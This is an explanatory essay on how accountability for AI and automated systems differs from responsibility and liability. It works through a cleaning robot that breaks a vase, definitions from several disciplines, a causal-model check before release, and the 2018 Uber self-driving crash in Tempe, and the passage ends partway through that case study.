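# Accountability for AI Systems: Explaining Unwanted Outcomes, and How That Differs from Responsibility and Liability

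## Three questions after an AI system causes harm

In one tradition of computer science, accountability means being able to explain why an unwanted outcome occurred, so that people can decide who is responsible and who is liable. Political scientists, lawyers and philosophers give the word other meanings, most of which involve a duty to answer to someone. A hypothetical accident illustrates the computer science meaning.

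*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) describes a vase in the middle of an otherwise empty room. The owner sets a cleaning robot (something like a Roomba) to work in the room and leaves. An hour later the vase is broken. What caused that? Who is responsible? Who is liable?

The robot is at best the answer to the question about cause. No court can order a robot to pay for a vase, and nobody can reasonably punish a machine, as Kacianka and Pretschner (2018) pointed out in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*. An inquiry that stops at the machine therefore misses the person or company behind it. The robot may not even be the cause, since nobody saw it do anything. A cat may have come in through an open window, or there may have been an earthquake.

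### What caused it

The usual way to check for a cause is the but-for test, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Here, the question is whether the vase would still be standing if the robot had stayed in its cupboard. Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Moore says the test is appealing because people care whether an act made a difference to what happened.

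The test is known to fail in some cases. For example, if the cat and the robot strike the vase at the same instant, each hard enough to topple it, the vase would still have broken if only one of them had struck it, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Kacianka and colleagues knew of such cases and planned to use a more elaborate definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which works from a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each.

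Calling something a cause passes no judgment on it, and even an earthquake can be one. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, add that a cause need not be the only or most important cause of an outcome. If a robot hits a vase, the causes include the robot's movement, its owner pressing the start button and someone placing the vase on the floor. However, NHS England has advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because it is associated with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, as long as everyone remembers that being a cause is not enough to make someone blameworthy or liable.

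Nobody can rerun the hour without the robot, so answering the but-for question requires evidence. Kacianka and colleagues provided a log, a time-ordered record of what the system and the people around it did. They made up the entries for illustration and had not yet run the experiments with a real robot. In the log, the operator reports starting the robot at 0 seconds, a laptop sends the start command at 3 seconds, and the remaining entries come from the robot.

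| Seconds | Log entry | What the timing implies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Start | The robot sets off down its first lane |
| 35 | Bump | 30 seconds of travel, then a wall |
| 70 | Bump | A 5-second turn, 30 seconds of travel, then a wall |
| 90 | Bump | A 5-second turn, then only 15 seconds of travel |

The bumps alone mean little, because this kind of robot regularly runs into walls. They become evidence once an investigator knows that the robot takes 30 seconds to travel a lane and 5 seconds to turn. It should have reached the next wall at 105 seconds, but it hit something at 90. The room was supposed to contain only a vase, which suggests that the robot hit the vase.

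The log supports the robot hypothesis because a bump at that point is to be expected if the robot hit the vase, and is harder to explain if the room was still undamaged and a tremor broke the vase half an hour later. The log doesn't prove the hypothesis, because other events could have produced the same entry. The robot may have bumped into the cat, which took fright and jumped into the vase, a possibility Kacianka and colleagues raise. Or the cat or a tremor may have already knocked the vase over, and the robot ran into the pieces. No entry records the vase breaking, and the last one dates from the second minute of an hour's absence.

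More facts can rule out some of the possible causes. Kacianka and colleagues conclude that if the windows were closed and no cat could get in, the robot is highly likely to have broken the vase. Earthquake records could show whether there was a tremor. A better log from the robot would also have helped. Recording its position every five seconds might have been enough, and so might recording the resistance at its bumper, since a wall resists more than a vase and a cat hardly resists at all.

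### Who is responsible, and who gets the blame

Not everything that causes a harm can answer for it. Much of this literature takes the terms "actor" and "forum" from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. An actor is a person or organisation that has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum is whoever may demand the explanation, question it and pass judgment. *Follow the Norm* (2026) is one recent work on AI that starts from these terms. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as examples of actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums. In the vase example, the manufacturer is an actor, but the robot is neither an actor nor a forum. A judge hearing a claim over the breakage is a forum, and so, less formally, is a flatmate who comes home and wants to know what happened.

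Nearly every case involves a developer, who builds the system, and a deployer, who puts it to use. Here, the developer is the robot's manufacturer and the deployer is the person who switched it on. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer the provider and excludes private, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A cleaning firm running an AI-controlled robot in a client's office would be a deployer under the Act, but someone running the same robot at home would not.

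Responsibility is a relation between an actor and an outcome. The actor had a duty, or the power to affect what happened, and failed or succeeded. If the owner ignored a manual that said to keep the robot away from fragile objects, the owner is responsible. If the company sold the robot for rooms with vases in them, the manufacturer may be responsible for leaving out what Kacianka and colleagues call a "vase detection mechanism". The log would be identical in both cases, because the robot's sensors don't record what the manual or the sales material said.

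If the cause was something else, a different person may be responsible, or nobody. No one is directly responsible for an earthquake. If the cat was the cause, investigators would look at who opened the window. An attacker who had taken control of the robot would be the root cause, but investigators often cannot trace attackers, so they would then ask whether the manufacturer had followed current security practice.

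Kacianka and colleagues describe the responsible party as the one that started the chain of events. Another of their examples shows that this is too broad. A drone has flown into restricted airspace, and there are two possible logs. In one, the pilot keeps sending the command to go left, towards the restricted airspace. In the other, the pilot sends the command once and the drone keeps going left by itself, although it is designed to hover when it receives no command. The logs clearly distinguish a pilot's decision from a machine's fault, but under this description the pilot is partly to blame in both cases for having started the drone.

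*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) has a better definition of responsibility. An entity is responsible for an outcome if it was committed to acting in a certain way, it was able to affect the outcome, and the outcome would not have happened had it acted normally. This adds a standard of conduct to the but-for test. Pressing the start button on a cleaning robot is normal, so it does not make the owner responsible for the broken vase, but running the robot against the manual's instructions does. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as acting normally, on which an owner and a manufacturer may well disagree.

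Blame is the act of finding fault with someone, justified or not. The flatmate may blame the owner for the vase before anyone has opened the log, and may be wrong. Kacianka treats blame as a social process in which one party faults another for violating the first party's notion of normal conduct, even if the other had never heard of it. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, the police first faulted her for crossing illegally. Blame then shifted to the safety driver, who had not been watching the road. Volvo, which had built the chassis, pointed out that Uber had turned off Volvo's collision avoidance system, and the maker of the laser sensor pointed out that its product did not decide when to brake. Each position depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and people took these positions well before an investigation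 could test the claims.

### Who is liable

Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished. AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, as Porter and colleagues note, so the duty can only fall on people and institutions. Liability often arises from fault. Section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* requires a person who intentionally or negligently damages another's property to pay for the damage. If the vase belonged to the flatmate, an owner who let the robot loose beside it against the manual's advice could well have to pay for the vase.

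The law can also make people pay for damage when they did nothing wrong. Under section 833 of the same code, whoever keeps an animal must pay for the things it damages. Careful keepers of working animals are exempt, but pet keepers are not. So if the neighbour's cat broke the vase, the neighbour owes the flatmate compensation, even after carefully shutting the doors.

Something similar holds for the manufacturer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. Damage to a vase counts, unless its owner used it exclusively for professional purposes. The flatmate would have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone at the company had been careless. In a recital, the Council of the EU defends this as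 the only adequate way to share the risk fairly. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes a related argument about machine learning, that victims bear the losses from bad luck when nobody can establish fault, and that liability without fault shifts those losses to those best placed to prevent the harm.

Someone can also be responsible without being liable. If the vase belonged to the owner who ignored the manual, that owner is responsible for breaking it but owes nobody compensation.

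### Why the explanation comes first

Kacianka and colleagues define the aim of accountability as providing "explanations for why unwanted situations occurred", which can then be used to assign responsibility and liability. They say the ultimate goal of any accountability system is to help the legal process, but they do not expect software to take it over, since legal proceedings will always need people to judge. They want the system to produce a list of candidate causes and suspects that a judge can use to settle a case or a developer can use to find a bug. The later paper by Kacianka and Pretschner makes the same distinction in the Uber case, where accountability required an explanation of the chain of events but did not by itself imply liability or punishment for Uber or the driver. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the idea to AI systems generally, requiring that someone be able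 to trace the system's reasoning after a harm in order to diagnose the fault and assign responsibility.

The vase example shows why the questions come in this order. We need to know whether a robot or a cat was involved before we can decide whether to read the manual or ask about the window. Porter and colleagues state that being a cause of an outcome is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but never sufficient for either. An actor whose conduct played no part in the outcome is therefore neither liable nor morally responsible for it, but if the conduct did play a part, further inquiry is needed.

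The order is not strict, though. Porter and colleagues allow that an investigator could begin with the duties attached to each role and work towards the causes. Courts can also sometimes assign liability without explaining what caused the harm. Suppose two guests had each carelessly kicked a ball at the vase and nobody could establish whose ball hit it. Section 830 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* makes both guests liable for the damage, including the one who missed. Legislators wrote this exception to the claim that only a cause can be liable for cases where the cause cannot be established.

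Such failures are common, and Kacianka and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that "We do not know" may be the best answer an accountability mechanism can give in complex environments. Their own example nearly ends with that answer, even though it involves only one robot, one room and one vase. AI systems built by machine learning are harder to explain, because developers do not write explicit instructions for how the system should reach its goal. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes harms that nobody can trace to a particular decision, data source or person, even where a partial explanation exists. Admitting ignorance still has some use, because it gives the flatmate a reason to hold off blaming the owner and shows the manufacturer what the next version of the log should contain.

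Most of the work therefore comes before any harm occurs: deciding what accountability will mean, checking that a harm could be traced to a person or company, assigning duties and keeping records. After a harm, investigators look for its cause and for why the model behaved as it did. Judgments of responsibility, and then of liability, build on their findings. The responsible actors give their account to regulators, investigators and the people affected.

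## What accountability means in politics, computer science, law and philosophy

Anyone who wants to make a cleaning robot accountable must first choose what the word means, because a company could satisfy one meaning and none of the others. An engineer may take accountability to mean a good log. For the manufacturer's data protection lawyer, it is a file of documents that proves compliance, and for a project manager, it is a single name in a chart. The flatmate whose vase broke wants an honest answer from the robot's owner, and perhaps an apology.

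Kacianka reports that Maranke Wieringa, who reviewed the research on algorithmic accountability in 2020, noted that many organisations were calling for more of it without thoroughly defining the term. Lechterman (2022), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, also found that usage varies widely. But Schillemans (2013), who reviewed 210 papers from six disciplines in *The Public Accountability Review*, suspected that social scientists overstate how complex such concepts are and underestimate how far they already agree. That may well be right within those six disciplines, which included political science, constitutional law and social psychology, but the agreement does not extend to computer science or philosophy, which the review did not cover.

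In *Accountability deficits in European 'Comitology' decision-making*, Brandsma (2007) divided definitions of accountability into those about giving an account and those about holding someone to account.

### Answering to a forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made his property holders give a count of what they owned, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. As Bovens points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the relationship has since reversed, and citizens now demand accounts from the authorities. The word has also come to be used more loosely, as praise for organisations that behave openly and fairly. People disagree about what such behaviour requires, so it is very hard to establish whether a given agency is accountable in this broad sense.

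Bovens therefore proposed a narrow definition with seven elements. (1) An actor stands in a relationship to a forum and (2) has an obligation (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct. The forum can (5) ask questions and (6) reach a judgment, after which (7) the actor may face consequences.

Under these criteria, a manufacturer that publishes a safety brochure is not giving an account, because it addresses no particular forum and nobody can question it. An owner who volunteers an explanation isn't giving an account either, because the owner was free to keep quiet. The obligation and the consequences can both be informal. Bovens counts the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence. Consequences must be possible, but the forum doesn't have to impose any.

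Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, starts from an older idea in political science that citizens who hand decisions over to a government need some way to control how it makes them. From a survey of the literature, Lindberg derives five conditions for accountability. There must be an agent who is to give an account, a domain in which that agent has some power to decide, and a principal who is to receive the account. The principal must have a right to demand information and justification about decisions in the domain, and a right to sanction an agent who fails to provide them.

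The two definitions differ over what the sanction is for. In Lindberg's definition, it is for failing to explain. A principal may also have the right to punish the decision itself, but Lindberg does not consider that power strictly necessary for accountability. For Bovens, the consequences follow from the forum's judgment of the conduct.

Bovens and Lindberg both use the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, to support their positions on sanctions. Ombudsmen usually cannot punish an office for a bad decision. Bovens wanted to count them as forums anyway, so he wrote "consequences" where others had written "sanctions" and allowed someone else, such as a parliament, to impose them. For Lindberg, it is enough that the sanction applies to withholding information, since an ombudsman can take an office to court for that.

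If the robot's owner tells the flatmate everything at once, including the warning in the manual and the decision to ignore it, the owner has done what accountability requires under Lindberg's definition. This is only the first stage under Bovens's definition, because the flatmate has yet to question the owner and reach a judgment.

Lindberg thinks little of Bovens's vocabulary and accuses him and his colleagues of reinventing the wheel. Their disagreement matters less to a system designer than its tone suggests. Kacianka drew both definitions as causal diagrams, with arrows running from the actor's action to the outcome and then to the forum, and got the same diagram both times. According to Kacianka, Bovens's actor reports regularly and Lindberg's only on demand, but none of Bovens's seven elements sets a schedule. The robot needs much the same log under either definition, but the definitions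 differ in what the people around it may do with the log.

Lindberg makes other points that are relevant to machines. Accountability requires a standard and evidence of whether the agent met it. In the vase example, the manual is the standard. Lindberg also distinguishes twelve types of accountability and warns that findings about one may not hold for another. For example, shareholders can make executives answer for profits because they have a common interest and real power over the company. People who use a service usually have neither, so a method that works for shareholders may not work for a flatmate.

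Finally, only someone with discretion can be accountable. Lindberg gives the example of a puppet, which cannot be accountable because it merely carries out another's will. Even so, some researchers now put software in the actor's place. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks whether people can request information from an AI system, discuss that information and sanction the system, and concludes that too often they cannot. Cranefield (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, proposes software agents that give accounts, demand them from others and use the exchange to improve. Such a program could produce valuable evidence, but a person or an organisation would still have to answer for what the program did.

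### Tracing, blaming, punishing and explaining

Computer scientists came to accountability largely through security, which usually protects data by keeping out everyone who lacks permission. In *Information Accountability* (2007), Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues argued that this approach had dominated debates about privacy and copyright for too long. They wanted systems that support appropriate use. Slides from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that published the report, define the goal as being able to determine afterwards what happened to information and to pinpoint any inappropriate use. The existing legal system can then deal with the offender.

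*Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that lets a doctor read the records of an emergency patient from another practice, even though she has no standing permission to do so. She gets temporary access by entering her medical ID and a brief description of the emergency. The system logs both, and auditors later check whether the emergency was real. A strict rule would have kept her out, because no program can tell in advance whether her reason is genuine.

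Tracing misuse is a loose goal, and Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt made it exact in *Accountability: Definition and Relationship to Verifiability* (2010). They were studying protocols for electronic voting, auctions and contract signing, in which every participant has a prescribed program to follow. Their definition involves a judge, who examines the evidence from a run of the protocol and states who misbehaved. A protocol provides accountability if the judge meets two conditions:

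- **Fairness:** the judge never blames a participant who followed the prescribed program, or does so only with negligible probability.
- **Completeness:** if the protocol misses its goal because participants misbehaved, the judge blames at least some of those who did.

A verdict may take the form "A or B misbehaved". Küsters and his co-authors reserve the term individual accountability for protocols where the judge can always name at least one particular culprit.

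The vase log fails this stronger test because a judge who had only the log could conclude at most that either the owner or the manufacturer was at fault. Naming the owner would risk blaming an innocent person. If an earthquake broke the vase, the judge should blame nobody, because completeness applies only to failures caused by misbehaviour.

Feigenbaum and colleagues define an entity as accountable with respect to a policy if every violation carries some positive probability that the entity is, or could be, punished. Nobody has to identify the violator, or even know that a violation occurred. For example, a shop that rents out cleaning robots might keep the deposit whenever a robot comes back with porcelain in its brushes. The household loses its deposit for breaking the rental terms, even though the shop never learns which member started the robot. Feigenbaum and colleagues wonder whether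 "deterrence" would be a better word for this.

The explanation view, from the paper that introduced the vase, requires less than either. It requires only an explanation that other people can use to assign responsibility and liability, with no judge or punishment of its own. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes a similar sequence. Records of how people built and ran a system serve as the accounts, and the forum uses them to determine responsibility before assigning praise, blame or consequences.

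Kroll also explains why after-the-fact review matters so much for AI. Engineers prefer to write down a rule in advance and verify that the system obeys it. But people often use AI for tasks where nobody can write the rule, such as recognising objects in photographs, so engineers have little to verify the system against. The same difficulty limits the definition by Küsters and his co-authors. A voting protocol specifies what every participant should do at every step, but nobody has such a specification for most of what a trained model does.

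### Being able to prove compliance

In the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), accountability is a legal duty. The first paragraph of Article 5 lists principles for handling personal data, such as accuracy and collecting no more than necessary. The second paragraph makes the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, responsible for complying with these principles and for being able to demonstrate compliance. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, call this a meta-principle, since it is a rule about following the other rules. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) stresses that the controller must have evidence of compliance.

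This duty applies even when nothing has gone wrong. If the robot sends maps of the flat to the manufacturer's servers under the owner's name, the manufacturer must be able to show that it handles them lawfully. A data protection authority does not deal with the broken vase.

The duty is also separate from liability. An authority can fine a controller for breaching Article 5 even if nobody has suffered a loss. Compensation falls under Article 82, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to it. The claimant must have suffered damage caused by the breach.

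### A kind of responsibility

Many philosophers use "accountability" for one kind of responsibility, which is judged after the evidence has been gathered. They ask what makes it fair for other people to demand something of a person and to blame them for falling short.

Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses what they value and so reflects well or badly on them. Someone who abandons their ideals for a dull but secure job may have been cowardly, and others may think less of them. But they owe nobody an apology, because nobody was entitled to demand that they choose differently. For Watson, people are accountable when others are entitled to make such a demand and may respond to a failure with blame or sanctions. Watson argued that because those responses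 are unwelcome, fairness requires that the person had a reasonable chance to avoid them. Judging someone's character does not depend on that condition in the same way.

Angela Smith thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility, which she calls answerability. A person is responsible for whatever others could, in principle, ask them to justify, which includes more than deliberate choices. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday did not decide to forget, but the lapse may reveal how much the friendship matters to them, and the friend can reasonably ask about it. For Smith, whether blame or punishment would be appropriate is a separate question and does not create a second kind of responsibility.

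David Shoemaker argued in 2011 that there are three kinds of moral responsibility. Attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns the judgments they could defend with reasons, and accountability concerns how they respond to the demands people may make of one another. A parent's love for a child who has done terrible things helps to show why he separates the first two. The parent may have no reason to offer for that love, and may even think the child does not deserve it, but the love still reflects much of the parent's character. Shoemaker's dispute with Smith depends on such cases, because her single category is enough if every attitude that reflects on a person rests on some judgment they could be asked to defend.

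An owner who read the warning and ran the robot anyway is responsible in all of these senses. The accounts differ if the owner forgot that the vase was in the room. Smith would still allow the flatmate to demand a justification, provided the forgetting reflects how little the flatmate's things matter to the owner. Before the flatmate imposes penalties, Watson would also want to know whether the owner had a fair chance to remember. In both cases, the robot's log can help to show whether there is anything to be accountable for, but it is not itself a form of accountability.

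### Names on a chart and expectations in the mind

Managers often use a RACI chart to assign people to four roles for each task. As Kacianka describes it, the responsible person does the work, and several people can share that role. Only one person can be accountable, and that person answers for the action or decision. Others are consulted beforehand, in a two-way conversation, or informed afterwards.

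At a cleaning firm that runs a robot in a client's office, the employee who starts the robot would be responsible and the site manager accountable. The client would be consulted about fragile objects, and the building's caretaker would be informed once the robot had finished. Responsibility in the RACI sense does not imply fault, so an employee who starts the robot exactly as instructed is responsible for the cleaning but may be entirely blameless for the vase.

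Allowing only one accountable person guards against everyone assuming that somebody else will answer. Lindberg quotes John Stuart Mill making the same point, that responsibility is void when nobody knows who is responsible. The chart leaves out much of what Bovens and Lindberg require. It names the person who must answer, but it includes no forum with a right to question them and no sanction.

Psychologists study felt accountability. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) describes it as a person's expectation that an audience they care about may evaluate their conduct, ask for an explanation and reward or punish them. The evaluation doesn't have to happen. In Kacianka's example, a tax agency's promise of random audits can deter cheating even if the agency cannot carry them out. Similarly, an owner who believes that the robot records video may move the vase out of the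 way, even if the robot has no camera. A perfect log would not have this effect if the owner didn't know about it.

Research on felt accountability also suggests that timing matters. Hall and colleagues report that people tend to think more carefully and judge better when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. People who find out only after they have acted tend to look for justifications and excuses. Knowing the audience's preferences beforehand encourages people to pick whatever is easiest to defend.

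### The vase under each meaning

In the table, the robot broke the flatmate's vase after the owner ignored the manual. In the row on punishment, the robot is rented, and in the row on management, a cleaning firm was running it in an office.

| Meaning | Who owes what | To whom | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration, with judgment of conduct | The owner owes an explanation and a justification | The flatmate | After the breakage | Whatever follows from the flatmate's verdict, from a reproach to a bill |
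| Public administration, with a right to an explanation | The owner owes the same | The flatmate, if entitled to demand it | On demand | A penalty for refusing to explain; punishing the conduct is optional |
| Computer science, tracing misuse | The manufacturer owes a record that reveals misuse | Whoever investigates | After the misuse | Left to existing law |
| Computer science, blaming violators | The designers owe evidence that separates violators from the innocent | A judge | After a failed run | A verdict |
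| Computer science, punishment | The household owes obedience to the rental terms | No particular forum | At every violation | The lost deposit, even if nobody learns who ran the robot |
| Computer science, explanation | The manufacturer and the owner owe an account of why the vase broke | Whoever assigns responsibility and liability | After the breakage | None of its own |
| Data protection law | The manufacturer owes proof that it handles maps of the flat lawfully | The data protection authority | At any time | A fine |
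| Philosophy | The owner owes care for the flatmate's things and an answer for the lack of it | The flatmate | When the conduct falls short | Resentment, blame, a demand for amends |
| Management | The site manager owes an answer for the job | The chart names nobody | The firm assigns the role in advance | None in the chart |
| Psychology | Nobody owes anything, but the owner expects an evaluation | An audience the owner cares about | Before and during the act | The reward or penalty the owner expects |

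The same conduct can meet the standard in one row and fail the one in another. An owner who confesses immediately has respected the right to an explanation but may still deserve blame. A manufacturer with flawless data protection records may have built a robot whose log cannot show what it hit.

### Which term contains which

Writers on AI borrow from all of these fields and disagree about how accountability, responsibility and liability relate. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* describes responsibility and liability as subcategories of accountability. Novelli and colleagues distinguish accountability from moral responsibility because either can occur without the other. For example, someone who is strictly liable must answer for a harm without being morally at fault, while someone with a troubled conscience may be morally responsible but have nobody to answer to. The trustworthy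 AI overview nevertheless cites Novelli and colleagues to support its basic definition of accountability.

Part of the conflict is verbal. The overview uses "responsibility" to mean a set of obligations defined in advance, whereas Novelli and colleagues use it to mean a person's capacity to act freely and with concern for their duties. Differences in how the sources relate responsibility to accountability are harder to reconcile. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, divide accountability into responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions, though scholars agree less about including sanctions. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* divides it into responsibility, auditability and redressability, meaning the availability of a remedy. Watson and Shoemaker instead treat accountability as part of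 responsibility.

The choice can change who counts as accountable in a particular case. Under German law, the careful neighbour whose cat broke the vase has to pay for it. If liability is part of accountability, as in the trustworthy AI overview, the neighbour is accountable. Kacianka counts people as accountable only if they are responsible, so the neighbour, who behaved normally and is not responsible, is not accountable either. Watson would presumably agree that the neighbour is not accountable, but because the flatmate has no legitimate complaint. Kroll has watched researchers from different disciplines argue in this way over what seemed to be a matter of substance, when they were discussing different subjects.

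### When an explanation is only transparency

An obvious objection to the explanation view is that an explanation can exist without it being clear who has been accountable to whom. Suppose the manufacturer publishes the robot's complete log online with a correct analysis of what broke the vase, but the flatmate cannot understand it, has nobody to ask about it and gets no reply from the owner.

*Seeing without knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argued that being able to look inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. Bovens had made the same distinction for governments. He regards open records as a very important precondition of accountability, but they do not amount to accountability unless a specific forum has to scrutinise them.

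Kacianka replies that causation is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The forum needs an explanation of the cause to do its work properly, and without one people assign blame too early, as they did after the Uber crash. Kacianka's later definition also includes much of what the objection demands. It requires a person or company that is responsible for the outcome, a causal model that shows this, and someone entitled to ask for an account and to assign blame.

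The reply works, but if a forum and an actor who must answer are both necessary, it concedes that an explanation on its own is only part of accountability, even though it is called accountability. Nobody can meet the duty by publishing logs. The claim that causation is necessary is also too broad, because it holds only when the question is who should answer for a harm. A controller can fail the GDPR's test without having caused any harm, and an owner who refuses to tell the flatmate anything fails Lindberg's test even if the cat turns out to have caused the harm.

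The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which Kroll recounts, shows how much a good explanation can accomplish by itself. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a software routine that had no purpose after lift-off crashed while converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits. The backup ran the same code, so it failed too. Bad data then reached the guidance software, which swung the rocket off course until it broke up and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million.

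The inquiry identified the cause in detail but did not single out any person or team. Programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have caught the error, but none did. Kroll does not call this a failure of accountability, though anyone who wants an individual to answer will, because the European Space Agency was plainly responsible as an organisation and the findings led to significant changes in how its engineers worked. The explanation was useful because it reached an organisation that had to answer for the rocket and could act on the findings.

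Who has to give the explanation also matters. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer in a public agency who ranks candidates with rating software. Management encourages her to use it for every case, but nobody has trained her to recognise the cases it does not suit. A rejected candidate may be entitled to her reasons. She can give them truthfully, but she does not know why the software ranked the candidates as it did. The managers who set her deadlines and the company that built the software know more, but they do not owe the candidate an explanation.

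## Checking before release whether harm could be traced to a person or company

The rejected job candidate had nobody useful to ask, because the people who understood the rating software owed her no explanation. Developers can look for gaps like this before they release a system by working out who could affect a harmful outcome and whether any of them would have to answer for it. Kacianka's *Designing Accountable Systems* proposes doing this with a structural causal model.

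### Variables, arrows and equations

A structural causal model consists of exogenous variables, endogenous variables and equations. The modeller takes the values of the exogenous variables as given. Each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables.

In the vase example, the outside variables could be whether the owner wants a clean floor and whether the window is open. The inside variables are whether the robot runs (R), whether the cat gets in (C) and whether the vase breaks (B). Suppose R depends only on the owner's wish, C only on the window, and B = R or C, so either the robot or the cat is enough to break the vase.

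To find out what would have happened without the robot, the modeller drops the equation for R, sets R to false, keeps the outside variables the same and recalculates B. If the window was closed, B becomes false, so the robot was a cause under the but-for test. If the window was open, B stays true.

Modellers usually draw the model as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another, which is a strong claim. The arrows are enough for a developer to check before release who could affect the outcome, but after an accident, investigators also need the model's equations to work out who actually affected it.

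### The four steps

Kacianka's check has four steps:

1. Name the event for which someone should be accountable.
2. Name the possible actors, who must be people or organisations.
3. Choose a definition of accountability.
4. Check whether the model contains the pattern that this definition requires for those actors. If it doesn't, change the design until it does.

Kacianka says these steps come from experience and that better ones probably exist. The first step makes the task manageable, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Causality-based accountability mechanisms for socio-technical systems* (Ibrahim, Kyriakopoulos and Pretschner, 2021) likewise builds a separate mechanism for each type of event, and demonstrates this on microservices, small programs that work together as one application.

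The pattern in step four depends on the definition. For both Lindberg and Bovens, it is a chain from an actor through a mediator to an effect, plus a principal or forum. In the vase example, the owner is the actor, the robot is the mediator, the broken vase is the effect and the flatmate is the principal. No arrows lead away from the principal, only towards it, because questioning and punishing people happen outside the technical system. A robot can therefore fit the pattern even if the flatmate has no way of getting an answer.

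A RACI chart needs a longer pattern, which adds a variable for each of the chart's other roles and one for the discussion with those consulted.

### The crash in Tempe

Kacianka applied the check to the Uber crash. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The facts below come from the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

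Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to do so.

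The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

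Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

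Volvo had fitted an emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car had no mechanism for resolving conflicting braking commands.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover.

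The courts and prosecutors therefore had to reach their own conclusions. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no further reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

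Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The local broadcaster ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The criminal case ended with a guilty plea from the person nearest the controls, an outcome critics of automation often warn about.

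### Three ways to share control

Kacianka compared three designs for such a car. In the first, the driver can take over at any time. In the second, the driver's commands go through the software, which can override them. In the third, the driver cannot influence the car. The Tempe car had the first design, since the driver could take control by braking, steering or accelerating.

The event is a collision with a pedestrian, and the possible actors are Uber, Volvo and the driver. Kacianka chose Lindberg's definition of accountability over Bovens's because an account on demand seemed more suitable than regular reports for events as rare as accidents. The RACI pattern did not fit because the model has no variables for consultation or discussion.

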